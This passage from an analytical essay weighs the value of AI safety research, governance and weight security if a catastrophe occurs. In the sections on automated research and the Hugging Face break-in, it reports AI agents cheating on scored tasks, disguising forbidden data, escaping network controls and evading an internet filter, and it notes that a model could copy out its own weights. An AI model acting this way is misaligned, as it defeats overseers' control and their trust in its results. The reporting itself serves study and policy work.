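The method still works with other numbers. With a risk of 25% and Hazem's total of 15,000 researcher-years, one more year of average work lowers the risk by 1.2 in a million. Hazem expects a new graduate to do 1.7 years' worth of average work before artificial general intelligence arrives, and assumes that 30% of it would not have happened otherwise and that half of AI catastrophes would be permanent. That leaves about 0.3 in a million for the whole career. At $110,000 a year, the middle of NunoSempere's range, the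 career costs about $400,000, so a million dollars buys about 0.8 millionths of future value. (Hazem's own headline result implies roughly twice as much, on the same inputs.)

NunoSempere also mentions a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Under its default settings, spending $8–20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the correct figure is $133–333 million.

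| Assumption that drives the estimate | Gain per million dollars, in millionths of future value |
|---|---|
| The whole field has cut risk by 0.01–2 points (mean) | 14 |
| The same (median) | 3.7 |
| Each doubling of effort cuts a 25% risk by a twentieth | 0.8 |
| $8–20 billion cuts risk by 0.6 points | 0.3–0.75 |
| Each doubling of effort cuts a 0.75% risk by a twentieth | 0.02 |

For someone who thinks the risk from AI is substantial, *a* is therefore roughly 0.3 to 14 millionths per million dollars. No experiment narrows that range. Hazem says nobody has measured the effect of a doubling, and took the 5% from a suggestion in a forum comment. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) avoids this guess by giving results in quality-adjusted research years, but it doesn't show how much risk a research year removes.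 *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates that the stakes could justify investing 5% of GDP a year, but only if the spending is effective enough, which the calculation doesn't settle.

*a* could also be negative. In the comments on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought the only hard part was making the effect positive, since even useless work distracts people and false signs of progress reassure them. Another commenter quoted Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small project on misaligned AI, which give it a 96.4% chance of having no effect and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. The objection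 is strongest against work that also makes products better, and much weaker against work such as a test that reveals a dangerous system before anyone releases it.

### Whether automation makes a researcher more or less valuable

To compare their agents with people, Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

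The comparison favored the agents, because they made about 150 scored attempts while the people couldn't see their results and try again. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

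In their other, more informative comparison, they started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 more. Both sets did about equally well, so starting from a researcher's idea gave the agents no measurable benefit, although the agents in both sets had read plenty of research published by people.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Similar work had appeared earlier in 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described in *A3* an agent that reduces sycophancy and political bias. Anthropic staff or fellows took part in all three projects, and the company would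 benefit commercially if its models were good at research. The researchers published their code, so others can check their work.

This could lower the value of a new researcher because *N* in Hazem's formula is the total amount of research, whoever does it. If agents multiply *N* by ten, one more year of the same kind of work is worth about a tenth as much.

But people have to decide what the agents should improve. The agents can practise only on failures that people have learned to measure, and the worst failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but some tried to disguise forbidden training data. The agents made little effort to avoid detection, and agents that made more effort might succeed. People could unknowingly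 accept flawed research on problems where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

Automation therefore probably lowers the value of a career spent fixing well-understood problems and raises the value of people who can discover a new kind of failure and build a trustworthy test for it. Wen and colleagues say the field has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. If one person's test lets agents do thousands of hours of useful work at $4 an hour, that person achieves more than they could have before automation. *a* per dollar donated could rise even while *a* per career falls for most newcomers.

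### How much would survive

Some evidence bears on parts of *s*, but any overall figure is an inference.

Papers and code should survive best, because copies exist in many countries. All three automated-research projects put their code online. Chen and colleagues also made each agent describe its method before testing it, and an AI monitor rejected descriptions that left out anything needed to repeat the work. Records like these would help people who could no longer ask the original team.

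An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much shared knowledge helps research. Removing the AI agents' survey of earlier research lowered the share of the sycophancy gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Stopping them from reading one another's results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Cutting off the internet made no detectable difference, which suggests that a good local archive might be nearly enough. But each comparison used a single run, and the agents' underlying model was probably trained on much of the literature.

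Over a century, copies of AI safety research would disappear unless people kept making new ones. Hard drives fail within years or decades, and survivors would have more urgent uses for electricity.

People are more exposed. Cold Takes notes that most AI safety jobs are in the United States and Britain, as are the biggest AI companies. A war between NATO and Russia could hit both countries. Researchers who survived might spend years growing food or repairing power lines. After a century they would all be dead, and any skills they had not taught to someone else would be lost.

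Laboratories depend on chips, electricity and staff, but small experiments need little of each. About 150 half-hour attempts take roughly 75 hours of training on one chip, and anyone with a copy of an open model can continue that kind of work. However, the agents themselves ran on Opus 4.8, which needs a working data centre, and much of AI companies' knowledge is unpublished.

The last question is whether today's methods would still suit the AI that people eventually build. They carry over to somewhat larger models. They also improved models from the Chinese Qwen and GLM families, so a Chinese laboratory that came out of a war ahead could use them. But these were all language models with broadly similar designs, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last when a model is trained extensively for other tasks. If that is uncertain for the same model, it would be unsafe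 to assume that the methods would work after a complete redesign. General lessons, such as keeping some tests hidden during training, would probably stay useful longer than a steering direction found in one model.

A rough estimate can combine these parts. Suppose papers and code account for 40% of the value of today's research, people for 40% and laboratories for 20%. The total then needs multiplying by the share of the surviving work that still suits the new AI and that its builders use. All the percentages below are guesses.

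| | AI countries not bombed, pause of a few years | US and Britain devastated, delay of ten years | Collapse lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code that survive | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| People who survive and return to the field | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Laboratories that survive | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of surviving work that is relevant and used | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| **Usable share of today's research** | **83%** | **39%** | **4%** |

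Nearly all the value of AI safety research done before a catastrophe carries over after a short pause. After a century, only 20% would remain, even if every surviving paper were still relevant, because the people and laboratories would be gone.

The usable share would equal *s* if each piece of surviving work mattered as much as before, but each piece may matter more when there is less work in total. Suppose that people did 10,000 researcher-years of work before the ten-year delay, and would have done 5,000 more without the catastrophe. Afterwards, 39% of the earlier work is usable, equivalent to 3,900 researcher-years, and survivors add 1,000. Each earlier year then counts as 0.39 years out of 4,900, instead of one year out of 15,000. On Hazem's assumption about doublings, that makes *s* about 1.2, so the earlier work would be worth slightly more after the catastrophe than without it. If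 survivors instead did 20,000 researcher-years of new work before building transformative AI, *s* would be about 0.25.

The scattered remains of a field might also be worth less than their share of the original, if the field needs a minimum number of experts and working laboratories to solve anything. For the ten-year delay, *s* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to a little over 1. For a century-long collapse, it is probably below 0.1, because whoever rebuilt AI would do so much new research that ours would matter little.

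### Whether a delay would give safety research time

If a war destroyed the main chip factories but left many safety researchers alive, those researchers might have longer to prepare for transformative AI. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, because the most serious failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. Researchers can try hundreds of half-hour training runs in a week, but not hundreds of runs that take days each. A delay would give them time for these longer runs.

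It would also let new researchers become good at the job. Hazem assumes that people produce 30% as much as the average researcher in their first two years, 70% in the next two and 80% after that. Someone who starts 3.6 years before general AI arrives would do as much as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. Five more years would raise that to 5.7 years, more than three times as much.

But that depends on the researcher having food, a working computer and funding. Donors may have lost their money, and governments short of food and electricity are likely to give safety research much lower priority than weapons and reconstruction. If military laboratories restarted first, the delay would give safety researchers no extra time, and many people who knew the subject would have left the field.

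Funders could cheaply improve the odds that AI safety research survives by training researchers in Australia and New Zealand and storing open models, code and papers there on computers that work without the internet. Food plans could also help, because a country that avoids famine can spare people for research sooner. If so, resilient food work would raise *s*, and some of its long-term value would come from preserving AI safety research.

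## AI governance before and after a catastrophe

People who work on AI governance create arrangements such as agencies, company safety rules and agreements between governments. These work only while someone upholds them, whereas technical researchers leave papers and code that other people can use later. The surviving share *s* of governance work therefore depends on who holds power after a catastrophe and what those people want. Governance can also lower *p*, the chance that the catastrophe happens.

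### Preventing a war over AI

Cotton-Barratt argues that a country falling behind in AI may have a reason to attack while it still can. If diplomats and researchers cut the chance of a large nuclear war by a fraction *g*, which nobody has measured, they add *pDg* to future value, while food work adds *pDf*. War prevention therefore does more good per dollar if *g* is larger than *f*. By Denkenberger and Pearce's guesses, a million dollars of food work averts at most 0.38% of the damage. To match that, a million dollars of diplomacy would have to lower the risk of a large war by 0.38% of its present level. With Grilo's hundredfold reduction, 0.0038% would be enough.

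Cotton-Barratt proposes, among other things, giving leaders better analysis of the strategic situation. A commenter doubted this would work, because research on pandemics found that trying to change people's beliefs had almost no effect compared with removing practical obstacles. Cotton-Barratt replied that health campaigns have to reach a whole population, whereas only a few people decide to start a war, and those people may be more open to arguments.

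In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says a channel could help because, if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. But an investor quoted in the same article points out that a hotline's value depends on what counts as an "incident" and who is at each end.

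Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December.

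China suspended an earlier hotline with the United States when it was most needed, in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed to reopen it fifteen months later but then used it little. Defence officials from both countries began new talks on crisis communication in November 2026.

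The new arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* were less sure, because Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress and his government had tightened chip export rules three days before the meeting.

If the war happens anyway, this work loses most of its value. Some of it could still help former enemies negotiate about AI afterwards, if they had working equipment and people who knew each other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the United States and China to form a habit of talking first. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system that could stop conflicts from starting or escalating.

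### Rules that survivors could inherit

Company rules are the easiest to change. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). So competition weakened the promise in peacetime, and a war would probably make the competition fiercer. Even so, Anthropic announced that August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

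Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. The accord is one page long, and nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on common auditors or tests, so each company can choose its own.

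On 4 December the accord was still voluntary. Democrats hoped to pass binding rules after taking control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that this would be difficult. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. By September he favoured "self-policing", which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a move in the other direction.

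Laws are harder to drop, but politicians can delay them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. It can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A week earlier, the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU can make American companies obey because they want to sell in Europe. If a war ruined that market, they would have much less reason to comply, even if the EU's officials survived.

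Several American states have acted before Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may continue to move faster than Congress, now that Democrats have won six more governorships. If a war destroyed Washington, a state government could carry on and enforce its own laws, but it would have little power over an AI project that the army had taken over.

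Published standards, draft laws and ideas would survive a catastrophe most easily. A government that has never heard of an AI company could still copy that company's safety rules from a document, as countries have long borrowed from one another's constitutions. The table applies the three scenarios from the technical research discussion to governance. All the percentages are guesses, and the last row weights each kind of work equally.

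| Usable share of today's work | AI countries not bombed, pause of a few years | US and Britain devastated, delay of ten years | Collapse lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements between governments | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Laws and agencies | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Company rules | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Published standards and ideas | 90% | 45% | 4% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **20%** | **1%** |

The corresponding guesses for technical research were 83%, 39% and 4%. Governance does worse, mainly in the middle scenario, because an American law binds nobody in a world that China leads, while a method for making a model honest still works for anyone who runs the model. As with research, each remaining piece could matter more than before. Even a weak inherited rule might help a lot if survivors had no other rules for AI.

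### Stopping a small group from seizing power

With AI, rulers could stop needing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, which is why MacAskill doesn't trust even a dominant democracy. People in AI governance try to prevent this by dividing control of the most capable systems, so that no president or chief executive can use them alone, and by having outsiders check for hidden instructions that would make a model serve one person.

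The agreements of 2026 do little to stop a company's leaders or a government from using AI to take power. The accord's signatories promised to watch for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computers. An independent board committee might also restrain a chief executive, but the accord contains no specific safeguard against a takeover. The understanding between Trump and Xi wouldn't prevent one either, because a dictator who personally ordered an AI-run army to attack his opponents would satisfy its requirement for human involvement.

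An ordinary election produced the strongest new check on AI companies and the White House. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027 and will be able to subpoena documents and witnesses. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations into AI and technology companies that lawmakers have promised.

After a nuclear war, a government might postpone elections and rule by decree, and the public might support it. Checking that power would require the legislature, the courts and a military that obeys the law to survive. AI companies' own rules would hardly matter once the state had taken over the data centres. It would help to pass limits on emergency powers beforehand, such as a date on which control of AI systems returns to civilians, because a frightened legislature is unlikely to pass them afterwards.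 A ruler could ignore such limits, but judges and military officers would have a clear rule to cite when refusing an order.

### The break-in at Hugging Face as a small test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP on California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

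OpenAI quickly tightened network access and monitoring, stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, less than seven weeks after the break-in, and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September another agent got past an internet filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a wider pause for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of its next one. The first pauses did not prevent a second escape, but OpenAI responded more strongly to that one.

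Inquiries followed within two months. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company noticed the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public. The state claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 cases public. If that is true, voluntary reporting missed about two-thirds of the incidents. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun its own inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so not every inquiry was a response to it.

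Five months later, Congress had passed no law in response. The New York law predates the break-in, and the accord is voluntary. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but this did not guarantee quick action. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

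The break-in suggests that after an AI failure with an obvious culprit, a company may become more careful within weeks, while legislators may need much longer. It is very weak evidence of what would happen after a war or a famine. Nobody died in the break-in, and investigators could read the agents' messages, reporters could publish what they found, and voters could react at an election. After a nuclear war, people might not know who was to blame. Any country that paused its AI work would also worry about an enemy that didn't, whereas the break-in gave no country a military reason to hurry. A government ruling by decree could act much faster than Congress did, for better or worse.

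### When governance fails or backfires

An agreement that nobody can check may be worse than none. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. By then, the treaty had given the programme cover for about twenty years while restraining the countries that complied.

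The understanding on military AI could fail in a similar way. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. An army that waited for human approval could lose to one that only claimed to wait. If either side suspected the other of only claiming to wait, the agreement would add to the mistrust it was meant to reduce.

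Efforts to slow a rival can also raise the risk of war. Analysts told CNA that Beijing is prepared to retaliate in kind against further American chip restrictions, which could damage the talks about AI safety. A voluntary accord may also weaken the case for a law if politicians think it has solved the problem. So governance work can have a negative *a*, and it can increase *p*, which technical research is less likely to do. These risks are a reason to favour agreements that both sides can verify, but they don't show that governance work does harm on average.

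### Planning AI policy for after a disaster

Where resilience work is worthwhile, Grilo thinks people should study how great-power wars, nuclear wars, pandemics and above all AI disasters would affect democracy and AI development afterwards. He does not explain why he puts AI disasters first, but doing so fits his view that AI poses most of the risk. An AI disaster would also change public opinion of AI more directly than a famine would.

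Such research could help people write plans for governments to use in the first weeks after a catastrophe. A plan might cover who takes charge of surviving data centres and model weights if the company or ministry responsible for them no longer exists, which training runs should stop, and how former enemies could check that the others had complied. Several countries would need paper copies, including those in the Southern Hemisphere that would probably suffer least.

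Hardly anyone seems to be planning AI policy for after a catastrophe. OscarD's essay on whether democracy would recover comes closest. Peregrine, MacAskill, Shulman and Boyd have each covered part of the question, but none has produced a plan. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Its report could include such a plan, but there is no sign yet that it will.

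Because the field is so empty, the first project could do a lot of good. Denkenberger makes the same argument for food. Suppose a million dollars pays for a good plan, there is a 1% chance that the government that later builds transformative AI uses it, and using it averts a tenth of the damage. The plan then averts 0.1% of *D*. Suppose also that half of the damage would disappear if nobody starved. A million dollars of food work would then avert 0.19% of *D* using Denkenberger and Pearce's guesses, or 0.0019% with Grilo's reduction. The AI plan would be about half as good as food work in the first case and about 50 times as good in the second.

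But like food work, such a plan helps only if the catastrophe happens, so it has to overcome the same margin to beat AI work that is also useful without one. Grilo's suggestion is therefore a strong alternative to food work for someone who has already decided to prepare for catastrophes, but it doesn't support his claim that the usual AI careers are better.

Grilo's list also includes work on China, a better understanding of India and Russia, and cooperation between China and the West on global catastrophes. Someone who knows Chinese politics well can help now, for example by judging whether Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts really disagree or only differ in wording. Few kinds of Western expertise would be more useful after a war that ruined the NATO countries and left China in the lead. But this knowledge is mostly in people's heads and friendships, and many of the experts live in capital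 cities that would be targets.

Russia and India both have nuclear weapons but are not part of the AI channel between Washington and Beijing. An expert on either country could help prevent a nuclear war or bring its government into an agreement on AI. But if a war between India and Pakistan left the American and Chinese AI labs intact, an expert on India would probably do more for famine relief and peace talks than for how transformative AI turned out.

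## Information security and AI hardware before and after a catastrophe

To use powerful AI without anyone's permission, a group needs either the weights of a trained model or enough chips to train its own. Information security protects the weights, and hardware policy controls the chips. A catastrophe could break both kinds of control, though a shortage might make chips easier to control.

### Why stolen weights matter

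*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million to train, and Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that price, $78 million would pay for about 12 trillion words.

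Someone who steals an AI model avoids most of the expense of developing it and also escapes the company's supervision. The company can't ban someone who runs a stolen copy on their own computers, as it could a customer who asked for help with a weapon, and it can't get the copy back. If the thief is a rival government, the theft also shortens the leading developer's head start, which it could have spent on safety tests.

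*The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of the funder Coefficient Giving, recommends the field but warns that better security may concentrate power or provoke a preemptive strike. A government that can steal its rival's model has less reason to bomb the rival's data centre, so strong security could raise *p* by the route Cotton-Barratt describes. It could also lower *p*, because a country that trusts its own security has less reason to rush.

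### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from password guessing to bribery and military takeover. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the physical protection and layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Whatever the cloud provider's data centre offers |
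| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Guarded data centres that only authorised people may enter |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, two independent layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | More guards, a record of every entry, no personal devices nearby, four layers |
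| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Supervision of everyone inside, storage with no outside connection, eight layers |

Experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a building. At one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about six months. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

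The leading laboratories are probably near SL3. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, also told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against nation-state hackers or sophisticated insiders who use advanced methods, and it did not think any leading developer had reached the required level.

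The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and notes that a model used inside a company could copy its own weights out. Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run, and it limits how fast data can leave its network. It has also made basic mistakes. In April 2026, it learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights. The article also reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, though closing the route would not have helped if the contractors had already copied the weights.

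RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Researchers have since published plans for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts a first standard for AI data centres, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings for running trained models, with links that physically carry data in only one direction. Their limited connections and fixed software would be a serious drawback for a company that constantly updates its models. Rosen also expects strong protection to slow AI development.

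Few people work on these problems. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced this kind of security with existential risk in mind, equivalent to 40 to 60 full-time workers. In a field this small, one more worker could make an unusually large difference. By Hazem's method, a year of average technical safety research lowers a 25% risk from AI by about 1.2 in a million. If security specialists have put in 150 years of work, another year does as much good as a year of technical research when the problems they work on account for 0.25 percentage points of existential risk. If ordinary security teams at AI companies bring the total to 1,500 years, the threshold is 2.5 points. There seems to be no published estimate of how much existential risk these problems account for.

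### What secrecy cannot protect

Through distillation, a rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. The rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

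Algorithmic ideas are harder to protect than model weights. Someone can explain a better training method in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, while a model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Researchers who fled a bombed city would take these ideas with them.

Users can download open-weight models, run them on their own hardware and strip out the safeguards. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot admits its best open model, Kimi K3, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 is better than Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Fable 5 was released in June, so if Moonshot is right, an open model overtook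 it at this task within about four months.

So securing model weights in peacetime mostly protects a lead of months, which can still matter a lot. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. Shortly before transformative AI, one doubling might be the difference between a system that helps researchers and one that replaces them.

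### What would happen to the weights

The higher security levels depend heavily on people. Even SL2 requires qualified security staff to be available at all times. After a nuclear war, guards might leave to look for food, and alarms, cameras and electronic locks would stop working when the backup power ran out. The servers would stop too, so nobody could hack into them from abroad. The main danger would be people walking in and taking the disks.

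Encryption would stop many looters from using stolen AI model weights, because an encrypted disk is useless without the key. But the strictest rules, RAND's SL5 measures, forbid any backup method of recovering a key, so if the keyholders died, a responsible government could not use the weights either.

Encryption may also become weaker. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency considers this a significant threat, though not an immediate and widespread one. It warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A thief could likewise steal encrypted model weights and keep them in the hope of decrypting them later.

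Some copies of model weights may be outside the data centres. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expects companies to end this. Keeping fewer copies makes theft harder today, but it also makes it more likely that one bomb destroys the last copy.

A government would often not need to steal anything. A military government, for example, could order the surviving employees to hand over the keys, and security specialists can do little about that. RAND mostly considers a foreign state that acts in secret, but warns that companies have a much harder time defending themselves if their own state uses its power against them.

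Anyone who obtained a model's weights could run it with fairly little equipment. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 32 Nvidia H100 chips, in four servers that draw about 40 kilowatts at full load. A diesel generator could supply that with roughly 300 litres of fuel a day. Meta used up to 16,384 of the same chips, about 500 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. After a war, a regional army or a surviving ministry might be able to run a model it could never have trained.

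How much the theft of a model matters depends on what the model can do. A system that gives good technical advice might help its owners repair power stations or make weapons, but it wouldn't let them dominate the world. If the catastrophe came just before transformative AI, the stolen model might be able to do much of the remaining research. The thief would then need far more than 32 chips to make quick progress, but might not need the original researchers.

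A catastrophe could also make secrecy more valuable. In peacetime, open models soon catch up with closed ones. If a war stopped all large training runs, nobody would catch up, and a closed model that had been four months ahead might stay the best in the world for ten years. For weight security, *s* could therefore be greater than 1, provided the weights stayed protected.

That protection could survive the loss of most staff if a company stored an encrypted copy of its weights in several countries and divided the key among, say, seven trustees, any four of whom could together decrypt the copy. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key this way since 1979. This would break the SL5 rule against key recovery and give spies more targets, so a company would have to decide whether it was more worried about theft or total loss.

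Open-weight models would help survivors who had lost contact with a company's servers, but would help warlords just as much. Hugging Face faced a smaller version of this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke in. The safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its investigators' work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

### From lithography machines to data centres

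Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. For the finest patterns they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that do this. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light-source technology from San Diego.

Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips and mainly pay TSMC in Taiwan to make them. Factories then package each chip with stacks of very fast memory, mostly from South Korea, and suppliers build the packages into servers for data centres. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and much of the equipment used in this process.

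| Stage | Shares by country |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands, 100% |
| Factory capacity for processors with features under 10 nanometres (2022) | Taiwan 69%, South Korea 31% |
| High-bandwidth memory (2025, by company headquarters) | South Korea about 80%, United States about 20% |
| Computing power of large AI clusters (2025) | United States about 75%, China about 15% |

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association published the factory figures in 2024. The American share has since risen above zero, because TSMC began volume production in Arizona at the end of 2024. The data-centre figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its data covered only about 10–20% of the world's AI computing power in such clusters.

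China is building a separate chip supply chain. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made fairly advanced processors without EUV by printing each layer several times with older machines. This method is slower and wastes more chips, but it means China would not have to start from nothing if the Western supply chain collapsed.

### What hardware specialists work on

Because so few companies can make advanced AI chips, governments can influence who gets them. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and many of the tools used to make them. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China. Hardware specialists help officials decide which chips to cover, since a company can get around a badly drawn limit by selling a slightly altered chip that is nearly as useful.

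American policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. In May 2025, Donald Trump's government scrapped a worldwide licensing system before it took effect. That December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026, his government tightened the chip rules again. Export controls can also apply to AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used them in June 2026 to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release.

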